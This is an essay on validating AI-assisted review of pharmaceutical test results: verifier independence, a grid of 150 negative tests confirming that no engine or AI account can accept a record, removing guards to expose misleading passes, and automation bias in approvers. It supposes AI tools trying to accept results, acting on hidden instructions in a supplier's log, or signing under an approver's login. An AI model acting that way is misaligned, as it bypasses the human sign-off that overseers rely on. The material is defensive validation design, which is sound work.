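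*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts three kinds of independence from the standard for checking critical software. Technical independence means the checking agent does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and perhaps uses a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's workflow cannot start, configure or stop the checker. A script-writing agent breaks this condition if it can keep calling the reviewer until the reviewer approves. Incentive independence means the checker's goal is not tied to the builder's success. A supplier would break this condition by tuning a reviewing tool to maximise the share of recommendations that approvers accept.

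Sion and April tested technical independence on three small software services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its own tests. A verifier then wrote new tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. They counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
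|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from another provider | 85.1% |

The fresh conversation did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. Typically, the builder had programmed a subtle interaction correctly but had not tested it. When the verifier read the specification before seeing any code, it raised at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs. A validation team can do the same with little effort by having the AI tool read the requirement and list what a good test should cover before it opens the script. For test 217, the tool might have asked whether a release lasting two seconds counts as a release.

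The result for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence because Sion and April compared only one pair of models and cannot separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability at this task. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens, the units of text that models process. The builder never produced a faulty program, so the study measures how well tests catch planted faults, not how often independence helps catch an AI's own mistakes. On one of the three services, the fresh conversation made no difference.

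Other research also suggests that changing provider gives less independence than it seems to. In the work on correlated errors that Tan cites, the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers, and a second study found models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models improve. If each of two tools misses a share *p* of faults and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

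*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and no correlation, 1% of faults get past both tools. With a correlation of 0.5, a figure made up for illustration, 5.5% do. In the second case, a company that assumed independence would underestimate its risk of missing a fault by a factor of more than five.

The study also supports not letting the AI tool reject results. One gate blocked a release whenever any of the same-model verifier's tests failed, and it stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this came from a fault in the researchers' test software, which ran some tests without their inputs. With the fault corrected, the gate still stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. People need to see which check failed and why, and Sion and April leave the release decision to a person.

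If one model has done the other jobs, the summary is the most important one to assign elsewhere. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, warns that a workflow loses essential information when it condenses several agents' work into "the agent decided X". The approver should see the engine's verdict, the log and each AI comment separately, with disagreements at the top. If a summary is necessary, a model should write it from the original evidence in a new conversation.

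### What banks do differently

Ahmadi Achachlouei describes the three lines of defence that banks use to check their financial models. The developers are the first line, validators who are independent of them are the second, and internal audit, which checks the validators, is the third. In the example, the tester and the AI tool's owner would belong to the first line and the approver to the second.

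Banks expect the second line to be organisationally separate, with the competence to challenge a model and the standing to change how the bank uses it. An approver who understands the log of test 217 but cannot delay the upgrade lacks that standing.

Under the same comparison, if the tester's department configures the AI tool and the approver relies on the tool's advice, the second line depends on the first for its judgement. The approver's department should control the configuration used for its own reviews, through someone who does not sign for results. A third line could then examine how both departments use the tool. PIC/S's draft already calls for internal audits of computerised systems, so a drug maker would not need a new department for this.

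### Small firms

A firm with three people in its laboratory cannot give each row of the duty table to a different person. A per-record rule eases this problem because two trained people can test for each other, each accepting only the results to which the other contributed. A rule that fixed each person's role would forbid this for no good reason.

The AI tool complicates the exchange because whoever owns its prompt contributes to every record it comments on, and so cannot accept any of them. With only two people, the other would have to accept every record, and the exchange would no longer work. The firm could have an outside specialist own the configuration, or switch the tool off for records that the prompt's owner will accept. Switching it off is defensible because a second person is required but the AI advice is optional.

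Two colleagues who always approve each other's work may also become lenient. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, so that nobody could count on a cooperative partner. Random selection needs at least three eligible people. A firm with only two can pay an outside reviewer to re-examine every high-risk result and a sample of the rest.

Administrator rights are harder to share, because clause 11.10 of PIC/S's draft makes no exception for small firms. But the draft allows alternative practices if a company has shown and documented that they give at least the same control. Reviewing the access log monthly would probably not meet that standard, since it finds misuse only after it has happened. Paying an outside provider to administer the platform is simpler, though the firm remains fully responsible for the provider's work.

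Small firms should also check their software's default settings. *ContextNest*, by Sulpovar and colleagues, defaults to an "ungoverned" mode for people working alone, which approves each new document on creation. That is reasonable for personal notes, but a validation platform with the same default would have an auto-acceptance path from the first day. Switching *ContextNest* to the governed mode later keeps the earlier approvals in the history, so a firm would have to find the automatically approved documents and review them again.

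If only one person in the firm can judge the evidence, an outside reviewer with suitable training should sign for the high-risk results under their own name. For low-risk results, the firm might let the tester also accept them, provided an approved rule decides each one, the tester does not control the engine's log, and an outsider later checks a sample. Simon and Zurko describe a similar concession in the documentation for a commercial security device, which let small companies combine two roles that the device normally kept separate. The record should state openly that one person did both jobs. Giving that person a second login, using an AI tool as the second reviewer, or having a colleague sign who cannot read the log would only hide this.

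## Testing that no engine or model can accept a result

A company's specification for the validation platform can condense its rules about signatures, states and duties into one sentence: "No record becomes accepted without a valid human signature." A signature is valid if it meets every requirement of the acceptance condition. One counterexample would prove the sentence false, so a tester can try to get a record accepted without a valid signature. A requirement that the platform "support human oversight" is too vague to test this way.

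PIC/S's draft Annex 11 calls for this kind of testing in two clauses. Under clause 9.5, only traceable tests count towards validation. Clause 9.6 places "increased focus" on functions that protect data integrity and keep work within good manufacturing practice. Its examples include access privileges, the release of products and results, error handling, interfaces, restoring from backup, and "boundary and negative testing". Logging in as the test engine and trying to accept test 217 is a negative test of an access privilege. It arguably also tests the release of a result, though the drafters probably had laboratory results in mind. The clause does not mention AI models or specify how many negative tests are enough.

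ISPE objected that clause 9.5 is too restrictive, because many valuable tests look for defects or missing requirements and trace to nothing in the specification. The objection is fair in general but matters little here, because every attempt to accept a record without a signature, even an improvised one, traces to the same sentence in the specification. ISPE also argued that clause 9.7, which calls for approved test scripts, would prevent automated testing. A company could probably satisfy the clause by approving a table of attempts and the program that runs them, because together they make every step repeatable.

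### The grid of 150 attempts

The duty table lists six kinds of account: tester, approver, administrator, test engine, AI tool and owner of the AI prompts. A record can be in five states: draft, executed, under review, accepted or rejected. A request to accept it can arrive by five routes:

- the platform's screens
- the programming interface that other software uses
- an imported file
- a scheduled job
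- a direct change to the database

Combining them gives 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 attempts. The platform should allow only the attempt in which an approver signs on the screen for a record under review, and refuse the other 149.

The 149 attempts include 24 from the approver's own account. A scheduled job that runs under the approver's name should fail, because nobody has authenticated for that signature. A company could let approvers sign through another route, such as a mobile app, but it would have to change the grid and show that the signer still authenticates each time.

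OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, describes how to run such a grid in its *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet*. The company keeps the permissions in a file that both people and programs can read, and a program works through it one role at a time. The file gives the expected response codes for each service, such as 200 for "allowed" and 403 for "denied". The program counts any other response as an error. A request that crashes the service therefore counts as an error even though the record stays unaccepted, because the platform has not refused the request.

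OWASP's sample program checks only the response. An acceptance test should also read the record afterwards, because a faulty service could save the change and then send a refusal. In the 30 attempts on records that are already accepted, the status would be the same whether or not the change was saved, so the test has to compare the signature and audit trail from before and after each attempt.

The following invented cases cover each route once. They run on a copy of the platform with the same version and settings as the live one. In test 217, the approver refused the result of run 1, and run 2 is awaiting a decision.

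| Case | Set-up | Attempt | Expected refusal | Status afterwards | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | Run 2 is under review, and the engine has computed a pass | Log in to the programming interface as the engine and request "accepted" | "Signer is not a person" | Under review | Engine account, run 2, acceptance refused, reason, time |
| N-2 | Run 2 is under review, and the AI tool has recommended acceptance with a score of 0.98 | Start a scheduled job under the AI tool's account that accepts every result scored above 0.95 | "Signer is not a person" | Under review | AI account, job name, run 2, acceptance refused, reason, time |
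| N-3 | Run 2 is under review, and the tester has current training and a working password | Open the signing page as the tester and try to sign | "No authority to approve this record" | Under review | Tester's name, run 2, signature refused, reason, time |
| N-4 | Run 1 is rejected | As the administrator, run a repair script that sets run 1 to "accepted" in the database | "No valid signature for this version" | Rejected | Administrator account, script name, old and requested values, reason, time |
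| N-5 | Test 305 is executed, but nobody has submitted it | As the owner of the AI prompts, import a file that lists test 305 as "accepted" | "Import cannot set status" | Executed | Owner's name, file name, test 305, change refused, reason, time |

After N-3, the approver signs for run 2 as a positive control, and the platform must accept the signature. If the platform refuses the approver too, the three earlier refusals prove very little, since a locked record could explain them all.

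Many of the 149 attempts will fail early. The tester has no database login, so any attempt to change the database will fail before it reaches the rule that "accepted" requires a signature. That failure is correct, but it leaves the rule untested. The company should therefore record which guard (any check that can refuse an acceptance) stopped each attempt. It may find that two or three guards account for nearly all the refusals.

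### Tests of conditions and timing

The one permitted combination needs its own negative tests, because an approver using the correct screen may still be ineligible to sign. The approver might have run the test whose result they are signing, let their training lapse or left the company. Each attempt should break only one requirement, so that the tester can tell which one caused the refusal.

Other faults appear only when something goes wrong partway through. OWASP's 2025 list of leading security risks includes "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses covers under *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*. On the validation platform, the relevant conditions are time-outs, failed writes, stale versions and changed settings.

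To test a time-out, the tester leaves a record under review, moves the copy's clock forward by 73 hours and runs every scheduled job. The record should still be under review and should have gone to another approver. The tester also needs to confirm that the jobs ran, because a stopped scheduler would also leave the record under review.

To test a failed write, the tester runs four separate trials, interrupting the platform before it writes the signature, before it writes the new status, before it writes the audit entry, and before the final confirmation. After each interruption, the record should be under review with no stray signature. The tester then restores the connection and repeats the request under its original number, which should produce exactly one acceptance.

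In the stale-version test, the approver opens a record, the engine attaches a corrected log, and the approver signs without reloading the page. The platform should refuse the signature. The tester should also send the signature and the new log at nearly the same time, several dozen times. This is one of the few tests worth repeating, because the outcome can depend on which request arrives first.

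To test changed settings, an administrator of the copy gives the engine's account the approver role, and the tester repeats N-1. The platform should still refuse, because the engine is not a person, whatever role it holds. The tester can also remove an approver's role while that person is logged in and check that the next signature fails. Clause 9.6 mentions restoring from backup, which can leave signatures and statuses mismatched if the platform keeps them in separate databases. For example, if the company restores Monday's statuses with Sunday's signatures, a record accepted on Monday returns without its signature, and the platform should show it as unsigned.

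### Why a well-behaved model is not evidence

If the AI tool comments on all 400 results and never tries to accept one, the company still does not know whether the platform would block an attempt. The record is also only weak evidence that the tool will not try later.

The calculation is the same as the one for AI-accepted screenshots. After *n* independent trials without a forbidden attempt, the upper bound on the chance of an attempt in any one trial, at 95% confidence, is:

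1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this bound in the design for bank model validation. Twelve clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of about 22%, and it takes 299 to lower the bound to 1%. With 400 trials, the bound is about 0.75%. At that rate, the next upgrade, with another 400 results, would have a 95% chance of containing at least one attempt to accept a result.

The real position is worse than the formula's result, because the formula assumes independent trials. Ahmadi Achachlouei counts variants of one case as a cluster, and the 400 tests all concern one laboratory system and used the same model version and prompt. A new model, or a hidden instruction in a supplier's log, could change the tool's behaviour.

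Permissions can be tested without this kind of statistics, because the platform's response should depend on the account, the record and the route, and be the same whichever model is using the account. A tester or a short program can log in with the AI tool's account and send the request, so the test doesn't need the model. One attempt per combination is enough until the configuration changes, and 150 attempts cover the whole grid. The statistical bound is still useful for behavior that no permission controls, such as how often the tool recommends accepting a bad result.

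Testing the whole grid covers only the combinations in it. If the platform treats deviations differently from test results, the type of record is a fourth dimension and the grid doubles to 300 combinations. If the platform keeps using old permissions for an hour after someone changes them, the time since the last change matters too.

An unlisted route is the most serious gap, because nobody will test it. The supplier's support staff may have a maintenance tool, or last year's version of the programming interface may still be running because one old report depends on it. To look for such routes, the company can list every account and program that has permission to write to the status field, then compare that list with the programs in the database's own log. Each new route adds 30 attempts, and each new kind of account adds 25.

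The grid also cannot reveal an AI agent that signs under the approver's login, because the platform would record the one permitted combination.

### How a negative test passes for the wrong reason

Unlike an ordinary test, a negative test passes when nothing happens, so almost any breakdown in the test itself can look like success.

A negative test can pass even though the forbidden attempt never ran. Programmers often write these tests in the form "expect an error from the following lines". Astral's *assert-raises-exception (B017)*, a page of guidance for Python programmers, warns that a test that accepts every kind of error can pass because of a mistake in the code's syntax, in which case the request never left the tester's computer. SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, points out that Python also skips the remaining lines of the block once the expected error occurs. If the last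 of those lines checks that the record is still under review, the test passes without running that check.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, report similar failures in a working system. AI coding agents had built a platform for a healthcare practice, for tasks such as scheduling and payroll, under an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records. One audit had stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, which left missing checks out of the total. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place but not that a usable backup existed.

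The same arithmetic could mislead a validation team. If only 140 of the 150 attempts run and all 140 end as expected, the report may well show 100%. The program should divide by the 150 attempts in the approved grid and show the ten missing ones as failures.

Sometimes the attempt runs and the platform refuses it for an irrelevant reason. The engine's password may have expired, or the tester may have mistyped the record number and received "not found". Astral's *pytest-raises-too-broad (PT011)* recommends that a test specify the message it expects as well as the type of error. Each case in the table above therefore gives a reason for the refusal. The company should ask its supplier for distinct reasons, because a platform that answers every forbidden request with "operation failed" is much harder to test. If the supplier does not want to show users detailed reasons, the platform can write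 them only to the log.

The test program may also share the platform's fault. Suppose the platform has a function that determines who may accept a record, and the test program calls the same function to get the expected answer. If the function wrongly includes the engine, the expected and actual answers match and the test passes. The expected answers should come from the duty table that a person approved.

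AI-written tests can have this problem when the model works from faulty code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that language models generated for three Python projects containing deliberate faults. In 8.4% to 16.9% of cases, the generated test passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so it would raise an alarm only when somebody fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes generated tests that run the right code but check too little, such as only whether it finished without an error. Such tests pass on both secure and insecure versions.

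These results do not mean that people write better tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared individual tests by four methods and found the AI-written ones comparable to the human-written ones. Its main sample came from a single tool, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 built and tested over several weeks of normal development. This differs from giving a model broken code and making it guess what the code was meant to do. An AI tool can reasonably write the program that works through the grid, provided it does not also decide which of the 150 attempts should succeed.

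### Nine defects behind perfect scores

Ahmadi Achachlouei's paper documents how long such faults can survive in a careful project, a set of synthetic cases and checks for measuring whether an AI agent adds anything to bank model validation. An early version passed all 15 of its checks despite three defects, a later one passed all 41 despite five more, and another passed all 62 despite a ninth. Design reviews found the defects, six of which have close equivalents in acceptance testing.

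| Defect in the bank evaluation | Equivalent in an acceptance test |
|---|---|
| A response in the right format counted as correct | A well-formed refusal counts, although the record has changed |
| The program under test reused the reference program's code | The expected answer comes from the platform's own permission function |
| False alarms cost nothing | A platform that refuses everyone, including approvers, passes |
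| The test plan left out boundary and invalid inputs | The grid leaves out an account, a state or a route |
| The comparison never ran the program under test | The forbidden request never reaches the platform |
| Missing outputs dropped out of the failure rate | Attempts that did not run drop out of the total |

One of the other three was the verifier that silently repaired tampered files. The remaining two concerned hints in the wording of the cases and credit for faults that ordinary tests had already reported.

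Ahmadi Achachlouei then built sixteen mutants, deliberately faulty versions of a program, to recreate the nine defects. The current 64 checks reject all sixteen, but three went undetected until Ahmadi Achachlouei added checks aimed at them. The paper therefore calls this regression evidence, meaning evidence that known faults will not return unnoticed. It does not measure how many unknown faults the checks would catch, and three newly worded hints still got past all 64.

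### Removing a guard on purpose

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did not trust a test "just because it passes." To guard against misleading passes, the operator's team of agents deliberately recreated specific failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks failed. This is a form of mutation testing, in which testers introduce a fault and see whether any test fails.

On the validation platform, the useful fault to introduce is a missing guard. There are nine guards to remove: the six requirements in the acceptance condition, the rule against contributors signing, the database's own rule, and the lack of write permission for service accounts. The tester removes one guard from an isolated copy, runs all the tests, and expects at least one to fail. If they all pass, no test depends on that guard. The tester then restores the guard and confirms that the configuration matches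 the approved one before removing the next.

The engine's request in N-1 breaks several requirements at once, because the engine is not a person, has not authenticated for a signature and has no authority to approve. If the tester removes the check that the signer is a person, the platform still refuses the request at the next requirement. A test that accepts any refusal would then pass without showing whether the check for a person worked. N-1 passes only if the refusal gives the reason "Signer is not a person", so it correctly fails when that check is removed.

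A stronger version of the test isolates the check for a person. In the copy, the tester gives the engine's account the approver role, completes every other requirement on its behalf and disables the database rule, so that only this check can stop the engine from accepting the record. The platform should refuse the acceptance while the check is in place and allow it once the check is removed. Seeing the record accepted is the best evidence that the refused attempt would have succeeded without the check.

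Before blaming the tests for missing a removed guard, the tester should check that removing it changed the system's visible behaviour. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026), a study of security checks for chip designs, included a mutant in its final set of 124 only after showing that it differed from the correct design in a way that a test could observe. On the platform, removing one of two overlapping guards may change nothing visible, so the tester has to remove both to see the effect.

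Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applied guard removal to a program that checks evidence files before publication. The program could refuse a file at 112 points in its code. Hill deleted these refusals one at a time, and for 75 of them, every test still passed. Hill had written 16 tampered files to prove that the program could refuse, but they detected only 10 of the deletions.

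Hill then compared two remedies. Fixing four known defects and testing those fixes raised the number of protected refusals from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, and both newly protected refusals came from the fixes themselves. Writing a test for each refusal raised the number to 112 of 119. Hill acknowledges that the second remedy took more effort and was partly bound to succeed, because it targeted what the score measured. The results come from one person measuring one program, but they are a good argument against basing negative tests only on past incidents. Hill's own measuring tools also reported success seven times while measuring nothing, including one perfect score.

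Guard removal cannot detect a missing check because it works by deleting refusals already in the code. One of the four defects Hill had found by hand was of this kind. The grid is better at finding missing checks because it is based on what the platform should refuse rather than on the existing code.

*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) suggests further changes for access rules. A negative test should fail when a prohibition is changed to a permission, and the positive control should fail when the approver's permission is changed to a prohibition. The paper also includes a change meant to test the default rule, which applies when no specific rule fits a request. The default should be to refuse, which matters when nobody has added a new kind of account to the grid.

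A company that buys its platform usually cannot edit the code, but it can test some of the nine guards by changing roles, permissions and workflow settings in a test copy. For the rest, it can ask the supplier to remove the guards in the supplier's own test system and provide the results. A supplier that has never done this may need persuading, and the company should count those guards as untested until the supplier provides the results.

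### When to repeat the tests

According to OWASP, most authorisation problems arise when developers add or change features in later releases without working out the effect on permissions. OWASP therefore recommends running the tests for every new release. PIC/S's less specific draft would require controlled procedures for any change to a system's configuration, components or platform, and revalidation after a significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

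| Change | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|
| New AI model or model version | The AI account's 25 attempts, after checking which credentials and tools the new model can reach |
| New role or kind of account | 25 new attempts, plus every attempt by an account whose permissions changed |
| New interface, import format or scheduled job | 30 new attempts if it is a new route; otherwise the 30 for the existing route |
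| Changed time limit, threshold or workflow state | The whole grid and the tests for time-outs, failed writes and stale versions |
| New platform or database version | Everything, including the removal of guards |

The AI account's attempts to accept a result are worth repeating when the model changes. A new model does not by itself change what the platform permits, but suppliers often deliver one with a new connector or extra tools, and somebody may have widened the account's permissions to make them work.

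Once a program runs the grid, the minimums matter less, because 150 attempts take a few minutes and choosing which to skip may take longer. The program should test a copy of the platform, because a forbidden attempt that succeeded on the live one would create a false acceptance. The company then has to show that the copy has the same version, settings and permissions as the live platform. The draft also expects periodic reviews to look for undocumented changes, "e.g. by means of configuration auditing". Comparing the live configuration with the last tested one every night would find such a change by the next morning.

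### What to keep for an inspector

The draft calls for executed test scripts as evidence and for screenshots only where relevant. For the grid, the company should keep the approved table, the program that ran it, and the version and settings of the platform. For each attempt, it should keep the request, the response with its reason, the record's status before and after, and the log entry. A summary such as "150 planned, 150 run, 149 refused for the expected reason, 1 accepted" lets an inspector see at once that no attempt is missing. The same file should include the results of removing each guard, any removal that no test detected, and how the company responded.

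A person has to accept these test results too, and the company should not record that acceptance only on the platform under test. If the platform had an auto-acceptance path, it could mark its own test results as accepted. A signature in a separate document system, or on paper, avoids this problem.

An outside comparison can also reveal gaps in the inventory of tests. Ferris and Bonilla mapped the healthcare platform's checks against four external security references that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That share is respectable for checks that had accumulated through incidents and reviews, but it does not show that the platform was secure. The operator's experience had not suggested the other 15 items.

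### If the company finds a path

Suppose an administrator restores an old configuration on December 1 and unknowingly reactivates a timer that accepts any record left under review for 72 hours. A tester finds the timer on January 12. The company should save a copy of the settings and logs before switching the timer off. If the tester changes the setting before anyone has copied it, the company may never establish when automatic acceptance became possible.

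Next, the company checks every record accepted since December 1 for a valid signature on its current version. In this invented case, 608 of the 620 records have one. Those records remain accepted because a person accepted each of them. The company returns the other 12 to "under review". If the company could not tell from the logs when the path had opened, it would have to check every acceptance since the platform went live.

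An approver then reviews the 12 as if for the first time and signs with the actual date. Backdating the signatures to December would record a decision that nobody made. The audit trail should still show that the platform treated these records as accepted for several weeks. Most of the results may well be sound, since the path skipped the approver's decision but did not alter the evidence.

The approver confirms ten and rejects two. One of the two tests covered a measurement export that the laboratory has used since December 15, so the company has to find out which batches relied on exported figures and whether any were wrong. PIC/S's draft would require the company to record the deviation and, if it is significant, investigate its root cause and its effect on product quality, patient safety and data integrity. The company would also have to verify that its corrective action worked, which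 here means restoring the old configuration in a test copy and confirming that the platform now rejects the timer.

A path that could also create signatures is a harder problem, because it puts the 608 in doubt as well. The company can compare each signature with the login records and ask the signers to check the list of decisions in their names. If neither check shows whether a signature is genuine, the company should treat the record as unsigned. If nobody ever used the path, no record has to change status, but the company must still explain the deviation.

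The company should also ask why its existing tests missed the timer. Perhaps the time-out test ran against a configuration that no longer matched the live one, or the nightly comparison of accepted records with signatures had stopped in November. In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the operator had the coding agent search for similar problems elsewhere whenever someone confirmed a fault. Here, that would mean checking everything else that the old configuration brought back on December 1.

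## Getting a real judgement from the person who signs

Assuming nobody else used her account, Joan Pritchard's signature on the second run of test 217 shows that she accepted the result at 14:52 on November 17, but not that she read the log or was right to accept it.

Manual review can miss serious errors, as it did at a court in Los Angeles. Companies that buy unpaid debts ask the court for judgments against people who never respond to the lawsuit. A court attorney has about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked trained law students to re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The students found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed an amended filing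 first. A company should therefore not assume that its approvers caught every error before it introduced an AI tool.

### Accepting wrong advice

AI advice can weaken a review in two ways. An approver may accept a wrong recommendation, such as the AI tool's conclusion that the two-second gap in test 217 was only a display delay. They may also stop looking for faults that the tool has not flagged. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

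Worledge and colleagues also ran the most encouraging recent experiment. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone. The others saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the quotes or tables it relied on. Each group completed 204 case reviews. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. However, the assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so following it was usually a good policy, and a company can't assume that would be true of a new tool.

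People reject some kinds of wrong suggestions far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors. The workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke a definition in the instructions. In a validation file, an approver will probably spot a screenshot from the wrong test more easily than a release that breaks a rule for two seconds.

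Workers who liked AI missed more errors than those who were sceptical of it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about larger incentives.

Expertise only partly protects a reviewer against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

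That experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, so it exaggerates the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

None of this is unique to recent AI. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which Tan cites, found automation bias in both experts and novices and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

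### Missing what the AI did not flag

The best evidence on the second problem comes from code review, which is fairly close to checking test results. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from a list of issues written by ChatGPT (GPT-4). These lists contained an average of 42% of the planted issues. Developers who had a list found a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help.

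That result is worse than it looks. If the developers had kept everything useful on the list and then found half of the remaining issues, the share they found unaided, they would have found about 71%. This assumes that the issues ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the rest. Instead, they kept 89% of the AI's comments, mostly looked at the lines of code it had pointed to, and added very little. They also saved no time.

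GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a newer tool would list more of the issues. The developers' habit of looking where the tool pointed may well remain, and it matters most for the issues the tool still misses. These are likely to include missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models checking clinical notes are worse at noticing missing information than wrong information, and that five kinds of fix did not solve this. People do not reliably notice omissions either. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues that the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of factual errors. A validation file with a missing step could therefore get past both the AI tool and the approver.

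An AI tool can also widen a search if the person directs it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, reports a test in which reviewers had one hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Those who could question an AI auditor about the underlying records found an average of 3.50 errors each, while those who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. Each group had four people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The contrast with the code review experiment is still suggestive, because these reviewers could ask their own questions and challenge the answers. In one session, the AI auditor withdrew an objection after a reviewer pointed to a figure.

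### Twenty wrong results among 400

A review can improve overall while one part of it gets worse. Suppose that at the next upgrade the test engine marks all 400 results "pass", but 20 of those passes are wrong. The AI tool flags 15 of the 20 and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms.

| | Caught among the 15 flagged | Caught among the 5 not flagged | Total caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
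| Approver without AI | 9 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Approver with AI | 14 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

Without the tool, the approver catches 60% of the errors the tool would flag and 60% of those it would miss. With the tool, the approver catches 93% of the flagged errors and 20% of the others. That is five more of the flagged errors and two fewer of the others, so the number that escape falls from eight to five. But the approver now treats the absence of a comment as a sign that the result has passed a check. Four of the five errors that escape are ones the tool also missed, compared with two of the eight before.

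Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of errors the tool flags. If the approver's catch rates stayed at 93% and 20%, the tool would have to flag about 55% of all errors for the approver to do as well as without it. Flagging 15 out of 20 is comfortably above that threshold. If the tool flagged only ten, the approver would catch about 11 errors, compared with 12 without it.

It also depends on which errors escape. If an unflagged error typically does more than two and a half times as much harm as a flagged one, missing two unflagged errors does more harm than catching five flagged ones prevents. That could easily happen if the tool is good at spotting cosmetic faults and poor at spotting missing controls.

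The approver looks worst when compared with the AI tool alone. Someone who rejected all 15 flagged results and accepted everything else would also have let five errors through. The approver caught one error that the tool had missed but wrongly dismissed one that it had flagged, so the human review did not increase the number of errors caught. But in the debt cases, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the differences were small and Worledge and colleagues did not show them to be statistically significant.

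### Eighteen seconds per signature

An approver who signs for all 400 results individually in two hours has 18 seconds for each one to open the file, read the log, compare it with the requirement and enter a password. The court attorneys in Los Angeles work at about the same pace, spending at most 20 seconds on each requirement. The law students took roughly 49 seconds per requirement unaided and 37 with the assistant.

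Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to describe checking. If an error is present and takes *κ* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

If finding the error takes five minutes on average, a signer has about a 6% chance of finding it in 18 seconds and a 63% chance in five minutes. Even if the average is one minute, the chance in 18 seconds is only 26%. Real checking is less regular, but 18 seconds is not enough for a log like the one in test 217 under any plausible version of the formula.

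Lijo's model also explains why a hurried approver may look efficient. Someone who believes the AI tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does will check less, finish sooner and let more errors through. With Lijo's illustrative figures, this saves about 12 minutes per task at first but adds 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are dealt with. In a small experiment, Lijo gave an AI reviewer an error rate for the drafts it was checking that was understated by the same factor. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment tested one AI model, not people. Still, a company would be wise to tell its approvers how often the tool has been wrong on this kind of test, rather than pass on a supplier's general accuracy figure.

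The platform can measure the approver's pace by recording when they open each piece of evidence and when they sign. A very short interval is good evidence that the approver did not read the log, but a long one proves little because they may have been doing something else. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones. They also spent no longer on the answers they got right than on those they got wrong.

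The signer is under less pressure if they sign once for the 340 low-risk results as a set and individually for the other 60, as long as the company does not count the set as 340 individual reviews.

### What one record cannot show

An approver can read every file carefully and still be unable to see some errors. The tool in Bhandari's November 2026 column for Pharmaceutical Online, for example, never rated a deviation at the packaging site above medium. It proposed a rating, presented a few questions to the person reporting the deviation, and drafted the content for the corrective action, so the approvers saw a complete and plausible file each time.

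That pattern appeared only when a periodic review grouped several months of ratings by site. If one in ten deviations at a typical site is high-risk, a single medium rating is unremarkable, but the chance of seeing no high ratings is about 4% among 30 independent deviations and about 0.2% among 60.

A trend like this is a reason to reread the records, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations.

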